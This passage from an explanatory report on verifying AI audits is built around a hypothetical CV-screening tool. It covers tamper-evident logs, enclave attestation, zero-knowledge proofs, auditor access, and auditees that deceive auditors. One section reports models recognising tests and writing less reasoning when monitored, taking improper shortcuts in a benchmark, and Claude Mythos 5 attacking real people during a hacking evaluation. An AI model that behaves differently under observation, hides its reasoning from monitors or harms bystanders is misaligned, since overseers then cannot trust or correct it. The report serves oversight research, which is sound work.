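The employer could negotiate a right to see the evaluation report, or it could test the tool on its own past applications. Testing for bias by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive personal data. The European Union's 2026 amendments extend to deployers, such as the employer, a legal basis for using such data where strictly necessary to detect bias.

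Even a complete audit trail for the error rate would not explain why one applicant received a low score. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) likewise argues that an organisation with a certified management system may still be unable to show what the claims in a particular AI-generated text were based on.

### Whether documentation changes practice

Supporters of documentation argue that writing things down makes people take decisions they would otherwise avoid. An engineer who has to list the groups a tool was tested on may realise that nobody tested it on older applicants. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) applied this idea in a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in neglected sections while they build a model, and found that it improved documentation quality in a laboratory study.

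When the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked developers to submit reports in 2024, every company that it had also assessed in 2023 disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some set up internal procedures to do so. The index therefore changed what companies disclosed, at least for a year, but it is unknown whether any of them built a safer model as a result.

To test whether users respond to documentation, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or none. They compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately, which gives developers a commercial reason to write cards. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the cards in about 40 minutes each. If an outsider can write a detailed card that quickly, a detailed card is weak evidence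 that the developers thought carefully about their decisions.

Critics reply that developers who decide what to document will select what makes them look good. In the Agent Index, developers reported capability benchmarks for nine agents, often without any safety evaluation. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general safety principles and disclose the evidence selectively. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside firm had tested its agents' security but did not disclose the method or results. These gaps do not prove that companies intend to mislead, since they may also withhold results to save work or protect trade secrets.

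Accurate figures can also mislead if developers select which training run to report. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found two cards whose developers disclosed that they had trained a model three times and released the best version. If such runs differ only by chance, the best of three will on average score about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. These two developers were unusually open, and none of the cards in the study gave how often training runs fail.

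Annex IV should make this kind of selection harder for the screening tool's vendor, because it requires "all test reports". If the vendor runs three fairness tests, its technical file should contain three signed reports, including any with poor results. However, the employer may still see only the result that the vendor chose for the model card.

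## Technical demonstrations of tamper-evident records

A vendor that has to file three signed test reports could still delete two of them before the auditor arrives, and an administrator at the employer could change the date on an approval. Auditors therefore need a verification trail, a set of linked records for tracing a reported claim back to the event or data behind it. They also need the trail to be tamper-evident, so that any later change would show. Ordinary software can make a log tamper-evident. Special processors and mathematical proofs can also confirm a test result without giving the auditor the model.

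### What the trail has to record

Many organisations already have most of the necessary information, but it is scattered. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) give the invented example of a bank investigating bad advice from its mortgage chatbot. The bank might find the model version in one system, the settings in another and the approval in an email thread. They use this example to argue for a single chronological log of technical events and human decisions. For the screening tool, such a log might contain the following.

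| Record | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fingerprint of the past applications used for training | Did the vendor test the tool on the same applications? |
| Code and model version | Version 212, with a fingerprint of the model file | Is the tested version the one in use? |
| Test run | Date, test data, settings, results | Did the test come before the approval? |
| Decision | Who approved the version, why, and on what conditions | Did that person have the authority? |
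| Deployed configuration | Applications below 50 points hidden | Did the test cover this setting? |
| Events in use | Scores, recruiters' openings, complaints | Did a recruiter open the application before the rejection? |

Each entry has identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can find every entry about version 212. Decisions include waivers, in which a manager allows an exception to the rules for a limited time or purpose.

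The vendor will probably not want to show the employer its whole log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that it could instead give the employer a signed reference to a test report with the report's fingerprint. An auditor who later sees the report at the vendor's office can use the fingerprint to check that it is the same one.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

European law will make part of this trail compulsory for hiring tools from 2 December 2027. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer in operation. The article specifies minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so the screening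 tool's vendor has to work out which events matter. The aai-institute's engineering guidance, *Record-Keeping*, suggests logging the system's individual predictions, keeping records of experiments, and giving datasets and training runs unique identifiers.

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, as Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. Under Article 26, deployers have the same six-month minimum for their own logs, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*.

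Six months is a short retention period for an annual audit. If an auditor begins reviewing all of 2028 in January 2029, the vendor may already have deleted all logs from before July. The employer would be wise to agree a longer period in the contract, within the limits of data protection law. Neither article requires tamper-evident logs.

The logs may also omit the most important information about the recruiters. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from poor oversight or unclear delegation. A log can show that a recruiter opened an application for two seconds, but not whether the recruiter felt free to disagree with the score.

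### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, and changing one character in the file produces a completely different one. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from that entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Here are three entries from the employer's log, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real 64-character ones.

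| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March: test of version 212 finds women scoring 6 points below men | START | 4f1a |
| 2 | 10 March: manager approves version 212 | 4f1a | b07c |
| 3 | 11 March: version 212 goes live | b07c | 91e3 |

Suppose an administrator later changes "6 points" to "2 points". The auditor recomputes the hash of entry 1 and gets d25b, which does not match the stored 4f1a. The administrator could replace the stored hash too, but entry 2 still contains 4f1a as its previous hash. Correcting entry 2 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the previous hash stored in entry 3.

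An administrator who can edit the whole file can recompute the remaining hashes through to the last entry. Entry 3 then gets a new hash, say c8f0, and the chain is consistent again. A laptop could do this for thousands of entries in less than a second, and an auditor who had only the log would find nothing wrong.

The employer's auditor therefore needs an outside copy of the old final hash, 91e3. The employer could send its latest hash every night to the audit firm or a timestamping service, and neither would need to see the entries. The administrator could then rewrite, without detection, only the entries made since the last hash was sent.

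The outside copy is also needed to detect entries missing from the end of the log. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain shows whether anyone has truncated it, but a chain that has lost its last entry still replays without error. Their open-source software builds and checks such a chain, and they mention outside timestamps as a way to strengthen it.

Nightly copies also make backdating harder. If someone fills in 15 blank approvals the week before the audit, the new entries will appear after months of hashes that the audit firm already has, even if the entries carry earlier dates. With nightly copies, the sample of 59 sign-offs would be much better evidence that managers approved the updates at the time.

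### Attestation from secure hardware

A hash chain preserves what somebody wrote in a log entry but cannot show that a given version of a system produced the recorded result. Cryptographic attestation can show this through a signed, machine-checkable statement that particular software ran on particular data. The statement comes from a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the processor encrypts the memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it.

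The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software as the layer loads, then signs a statement listing the hashes. The vendor and the auditor check the signature against the certificate and compare the hashes with those of software they have already inspected. The statement must also include a fresh random number from each of them, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The vendor then sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test, releases the score and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

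The auditor never sees the model. The vendor never sees the test questions, so it cannot train the tool on them.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an early prototype on Amazon's cloud. They ran 500 prompts from each of three common benchmarks through Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs such models, so it produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Inside the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in its price table this is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

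The enclave's limited memory also forced the researchers to compress the model. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. Their protocol can attest that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but an auditor should not assume that both would get the same score.

Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave that included an Nvidia H100 GPU. The questions, on subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm, came from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never put to any model. Staff of AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. The paper cites Nvidia for an overhead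 of less than 5% and does not report the model's scores.

The slowdown measured in other studies depends on the equipment and settings. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that responses took about 21% to 30% longer in an enclave. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of 1% to 3% on newer Nvidia chips with careful configuration, and 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Even a 40% loss is tolerable for a test that runs once per release. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing cost.

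Attestation moves trust from the vendor to the chip maker, whose keys and firmware must be sound. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on such hardware, including one that used malicious interrupts to break into protected virtual machines. The Gemini test also required trust in Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud. Google's service signed and verified the attestation, outsiders could not reproduce the operating system builds, and some of the code that ran the model remained secret. AVERI knew about the secret code and accepted the arrangement. The test therefore protected the questions better against accidental leaks than against a deliberate attempt by Google to obtain them.

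*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) is the proposal closest to the hiring example. It would use enclaves when AI helps assess applications for public grants. An applicant's score could come with a statement of which model and instructions produced it.

### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on a chip maker. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. It can then prove that a model with those parameters turned a particular application into a particular score. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the vendor does this by rewriting the whole computation as equations and showing that it knows values that satisfy them all.

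Checking every equation would be as much work as running the model, so the verifier relies on random challenges. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a sum of products. A method called sumcheck can verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, which means 30 rounds for about a billion terms. In each round the vendor supplies a short polynomial, such as ax² + bx + c, and the verifier picks a random value of x at which to test it. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two values of x. If the verifier chooses from two billion values, a false polynomial passes with a probability of at most

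2 / 2,000,000,000 = 1 in a billion.

Practical systems choose from far larger sets, and mask the vendor's answers so that they give away nothing about the model.

Producing these proofs takes the vendor far more work than checking them takes the verifier. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply such proofs to evaluations of many kinds of model. Proving a single token from a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes). For a small random forest, an older type of model that combines many decision trees, a proof took 2.9 seconds. If the screening tool were a random forest of that size, the vendor could prove its scores for 20,000 past applications in about 16 hours. With the language model, the same job would take about 21 months on one machine.

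Two years later, researchers can prove the output of models more than 100,000 times larger. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that runs on one GPU, and compares it with FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic.

| System | Largest model in the comparison | Time to prove | Hides the parameters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl (2024) | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s for one token | Yes | South and colleagues |
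| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes | Solberg |

The table is a poor basis for ranking the systems because the times come from different machines and the proofs cover different things. Reported times vary widely even for the same system. For zkLLM on a model with seven billion parameters, Xia and colleagues measured 47.8 seconds with a 2,048-token prompt, while *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388.3 seconds.

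By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's most likely next token. This would suit a screening tool that gave its score as a single token. If each application fitted into 1,024 tokens, the vendor could prove all 20,000 scores on one GPU in a little over two days.

Proving is still much slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as ordinary computation, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal service needs to process a prompt. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product. It also reported demonstrations only for small models, a finding that FlashProve has since made outdated. Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which is too much for every chatbot reply but little for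 a hiring decision.

The vendor would not have to prove every score. South and colleagues suggest giving the user the answer at once and the proof later, or only when someone challenges the result. An auditor could pick 59 of last year's scores at random and demand a proof for each. If all 59 succeeded, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the scores came from a different model, by the same calculation as for the sign-offs.

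A buyer could easily overlook that Sable and FlashProve prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can vary from run to run. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The proof is therefore useful only if the vendor also runs the whole-number version for its customers.

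Song avoids this problem by checking random parts of the computation that the vendor's normal software performed. If a share *s* of the work is wrong, the probability that *k* random checks all miss it is (1 − *s*)ᵏ. At the default settings, the vendor could get just under half of the work wrong in every response and still pass. The checks would therefore catch a vendor that swapped in a cheaper model for an entire response, but not one that cheated on a smaller scale. Lowering the limit to 10% of the work raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of checking by about 6.6.

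Researchers have extended the proofs to training and to AI agents. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, takes two to four minutes for models of three to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. This would be expensive for a vendor that often retrains its tool. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof of a complete run of a coding assistant that took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check. For agents that use outside tools, a proof can confirm how the model handled a web page or database entry, but Song points out that it cannot establish that the content was true.

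### Genuine records of misleading tests

All these methods can protect a false statement as well as a true one. If an engineer types "2 points" into the log on 9 March when the test found 6, the hash chain will preserve the false number. The employer can reduce this risk by having the test software write the entry itself, and an enclave reduces it further. Neither can show that a manager read the results before approving the version.

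A log can also be intact but incomplete. The vendor might run three versions of the tool through a fairness test outside the log, then repeat the test inside an enclave with only the best one. The attested score would be real, but the log would omit the other two versions. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public chatbot leaderboard and published the best result. The auditor could prevent this by keeping the test questions secret and allowing each vendor a fixed number of attempts.

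Even a valid attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", as South and colleagues put it. The vendor could validly prove the equal error rates on its model card, but those rates don't show how often the tool overlooks suitable women. An auditor who knew to ask could also demand a proof of the error rates among suitable applicants, but no proof could show whether the recruiters had judged suitability fairly.

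To show which model the employer is using, Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave attach a statement to every answer, linking it to the tested model. Any change to the model breaks the link, so at 400 updates a year the vendor would need an automatic test for each release. The link also doesn't cover anything outside the model, such as the program that garbles some applicants' CVs before scoring or the setting that hides everyone below 50, unless the employer runs these inside the enclave too.

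These gaps help explain why Brundage and colleagues think the top two of their four assurance levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At those two levels, auditors rely least on the company's word.

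## Formal results on what an auditor's access can establish

What an auditor can see largely determines how much they must take on the company's word. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into types. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it performs on each input. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

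| Access | What the auditor can examine | Example with the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Submit applications and compare the scores |
| Limited internals (grey-box) | Some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an output | See how close an applicant came to a higher score |
| Full internals (white-box) | All parameters and calculations; the auditor can also retrain a copy | Look inside the model for a signal that separates men from women |
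| Training data and methods (outside-the-box) | Code, datasets, design choices, the developer's own test results | Learn that recruiters from a single firm labelled all the training applications |
| The organisation's records and staff | Approvals, minutes, interviews | Ask why a manager waived a failed test |

Casper and colleagues count documents of all kinds as outside-the-box access, so the term can mean a two-page model card or a complete training record. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors of frontier AI companies to interview staff, read governance records, and see how the company allocates its computing power.

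### The case against query-only audits

An auditor who can only query a system can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but cannot prove that there are no others. A CV-screening tool, for example, accepts any CV, and nobody can try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones might cause trouble. Casper and colleagues write that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system.

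An auditor also learns little about causes from queries. If a CV gets a low score, the fault may lie in the ranking model or in the program that extracted the text, and the auditor cannot test the two separately. The auditor can delete a line from the CV and see whether the score changes, but such experiments often give a misleading picture of what drove the decision. Asking a language model to explain itself is no more reliable, since its stated reasons often differ from its actual reasoning.

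An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of searching blindly. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which it did not do so. An auditor with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal values distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, the model has no basis for treating the two groups differently. The same check could test whether the screening tool's internal values distinguish applicants by sex. Retraining a copy of a model can also reveal harmful abilities that the developer had suppressed and that queries miss, because a little further training sometimes brings them back.

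Information from outside the model helps auditors trace a problem to its source. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who has read the developer's test results can also concentrate on what the developer did not test.

White-box access does not provide guarantees either. A check that finds no trace of the applicant's sex may have been too weak to detect it. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting models are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an unsolved problem. They argue only that white-box access gives the auditor much more evidence.

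Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets, or a model that criminals could misuse. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical:** The auditor runs analyses through an interface that never releases the parameters. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one.
- **Physical:** The auditor works in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.
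- **Legal:** Contracts impose confidentiality and the law punishes conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

They argue that these measures could reduce the risk to roughly that posed by the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. The technical safeguard is the least settled. Some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct parameters the interface was supposed to protect, so someone would have to rule on disputed requests.

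In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that any informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because queries provide concrete evidence about the specific system, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since the minimum may not be enough. Cen and Alur also write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but this is true only if the auditor's queries resemble real use and the system treats them the same way as real use.

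### How many queries an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of women the screening tool scores at 50 or above, the employer's cut-off. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far a sample is likely to stray from the truth. If the true share is *p*, and the auditor finds a share *p̂* in *n* independent random queries, then

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

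For a margin ε of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05. This requires

*n* ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4,611.1,

or 4,612 queries. The auditor needs as many again for men, which makes 9,224.

Even then, the estimated gap between men and women is less certain than the estimate for either group. If one estimate is 2 points too high and the other 2 points too low, the gap is off by 4 points. To estimate the gap to within 2 points at 95% confidence, the same kind of bound requires 9,223 queries per group. Each additional group, such as applicants over 50, requires more queries.

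Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds whatever the true share is. The usual normal approximation needs about 2,401 queries per group in the worst case, when the tool selects half of the applicants, and about 865 when it selects a tenth. Both methods need many more queries for greater precision. Halving the margin to 1 point raises Hoeffding's figure to 18,445.

Software can handle these numbers, but the employer receives only several thousand applications a year, so the auditor would have to borrow or invent the rest. Making small variations on fifty invented CVs would not produce 4,612 independent queries. The vendor would also have to keep one version available throughout the test, because 400 updates a year means a new version about every 22 hours.

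A more basic limitation is that the result applies only to the kind of applications the auditor sent. Suppose the tool selects 30% of women whose CVs have a simple layout and 20% of those whose CVs have two columns. If a tenth of the test CVs have two columns, the auditor will find a rate near 29%. If half of the real applicants use two columns, the true rate is 25%, which is outside the auditor's margin of 2 points. Another million queries from the same collection would not help, but the auditor could find the problem by comparing the test CVs with the employer's real applications.

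An auditor can also estimate an average accurately but miss rare failures. If the tool badly misreads one application in 10,000, there is a 63% chance that 4,612 queries will include none of the misread applications.

### When the auditee can recognise the queries

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) considers a company that runs a special interface for auditors, so it can recognize their queries and answer them differently from customers' queries. The researchers prove that if this interface is the auditor's only source and its answers meet the fairness threshold, the auditor cannot detect the deception with any number of queries.

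A fair company could have given exactly the same answers as one that only appears fair. The auditor would see the same evidence in both cases, so no calculation on that evidence can tell the two companies apart. More queries only give the auditor a more precise picture of the interface.

The revised paper also gives a formula for how much a company must alter before the auditor can no longer detect it. As printed, the formula gives a negative amount for every possible selection rate, so it is safer to rely on the general argument.

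The proof describes a worst case. An auditor who sends applications through an ordinary customer's account is harder to recognise, and most companies may have no wish to deceive anyone. But during the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found that data from TikTok's official interface did not match what users saw on the site. They could notice this only because they had both sources, and a mismatch alone does not show whether deceit or a fault caused it.

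A second source that the company does not control therefore restores much of what the auditor lost, even if that source is imperfect. In one of the paper's examples, the auditors' interface to a hiring tool has a field for sex, while the public application form has only text, so the auditor guesses the applicant's sex from the first name. For French names, this guess is right 94.2% of the time. The researchers tried the method in a simulation with census data, where a model selected women at 24% of the rate for men, far below the 80% threshold that the paper takes from US employment guidelines. The auditor used a test designed to accuse an honest company no more than 5% of the time. With 127 cross-checks in a total of 750 queries, the auditor detected the deception 70% of the time.

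Cross-checks use queries that the auditor could otherwise use to measure fairness. At the setting where the paper reports certain detection, the error on the fairness estimate was 57.2%, which is too large for judging an 80% threshold. The auditor must also find out independently how often the two sources would disagree by accident. If the company supplies that figure, it can choose one high enough to make any mismatch look accidental.

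In the hiring example, the employer's logs are a second source, because they contain the scores that the tool gave to real applicants. The auditor can resubmit some of those applications through the vendor's audit interface and compare the scores. If the same version always gives the same application the same score, even one mismatch needs an explanation. A random sample of 59 comparisons with no mismatches would be as informative as the clean sample of 59 sign-offs. Cryptographic attestation is another way to confirm that the same model produced both sets of scores.

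In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor who has a set of cases with known correct answers and becomes suspicious when the company's answers disagree with too many of them. They prove that this check fails if the company knows what the auditor expects, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. Public test data is therefore a poor safeguard, since the company can see it too.

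Private data works better, but it often doesn't prevent deception completely. Simulated audits with 100 to 5,000 queries tested models that predicted employment from census records or recognised features in photographs of celebrities. Companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. With more queries, the gap they could hide shrank to zero for recognising a smile, but not in the other cases. Smiles are easy to recognise, so an honest company's model makes few mistakes and the auditor can treat a moderate number of errors as suspicious. On harder tasks, the auditor has to tolerate more errors because honest companies' models also make them, which leaves room for deception. Judging whether someone suits a job is probably one of the harder tasks, because experienced recruiters disagree about it.

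Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the company. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that a company never changes an answer it has already given, and that the auditor knows which family of models it uses. Each answer then rules out some models, and the auditor can stop once the remaining models are about equally fair. Even under these assumptions, some models are harder to audit than others, and choosing queries more cleverly does not make up for the difference. An auditor who relies on such a guarantee needs evidence for the assumptions, which usually means access to the company's records.

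### Models that suspect a test

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested, without anyone at the company intending this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines frontier models before their release. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. According to the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

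In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that AI agents wrote much less of their reasoning when told a monitor was watching. This matters to auditors who use written reasoning as evidence of why a model acted as it did.

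A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and a false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

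A small experiment on a newer model points the other way. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to take an improper shortcut, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. The two results may be compatible, since the added line mentioned behaviour, which hinted at the test's purpose.

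An auditor faces much the same problem here as in the case of the company with two interfaces. The auditor measures how a model behaves when it may detect that it is being tested, but the reader of the report wants to know how it behaves in use. Repeating the test thousands of times reduces only the error in measuring behavior under test. Records of real use can serve as a second source, as they did for Hsu and Arnesen, but an outside auditor can make that comparison only if the developer shares the records.

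Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour, since a model may behave well because it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real. However, Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the failure rate in a test may be higher than the rate in use.

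The screening tool is unlikely to have this problem if it is a simple ranking model, but if the vendor built it on a recent language model, it might well identify a batch of overly tidy CVs as a test.

### Four proposed levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much an auditor of a frontier AI company could see and how much the auditor had to assume.

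| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited non-public information, mainly about a particular system | Heavy | Conclusions about that system, if the company's information is right |
| 2 | More non-public information, with a view of risks across the company | Lower | Stronger conclusions about both system and company |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Lower still | Higher, but short of ruling out serious deception |
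| 4 | As at level 3, with the fewest untested assumptions | Lowest | High enough to rule out deception that would matter to the conclusion |

Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice. Most outside assessors work with public information and public products. Those who see more usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes. The paper recommends level 1 as the starting point for all frontier AI, and recommends that the most advanced developers reach level 2 soon.

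Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible because the necessary technology and working methods are immature. Auditors would need to examine a company's most sensitive information without risking leaks, and to cover everything from computing hardware to how managers make safety decisions. Few organisations have all the expertise for this, so the paper suggests consortia and subcontracting. It also suggests research funding and trial audits, first at level 3 and later at level 4. The formal results help explain why level 4 is so demanding. To rule out deception, an auditor needs independent evidence at every point where a company could show one thing and do another, including evidence about models that the company uses only internally.

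The levels are a proposal that ranks kinds of evidence by Brundage and colleagues' judgement. They do not measure how often audits at each level reach the right conclusion. According to the paper, its many contributors did not all endorse every claim. Two audits at level 2 could rest on quite different records, so the label cannot replace the plain account of the auditor's access and methods that Casper and colleagues ask for in every audit report.

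## Experiments on auditor independence and published findings

Even an auditor with full access to a system may withhold unfavorable findings if the auditee can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where four economists and the pollution regulator tested a different way of choosing, paying and checking auditors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

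Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times a year to measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and the plant traditionally chose and paid them. The scheme had formal safeguards. For example, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

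The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
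- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers had readings repeated at some plants under the old rules. For particulates (fine dust and soot), auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The repeat readings put only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors had apparently invented figures low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

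Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on more honest firms volunteering for the experiment. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

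About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

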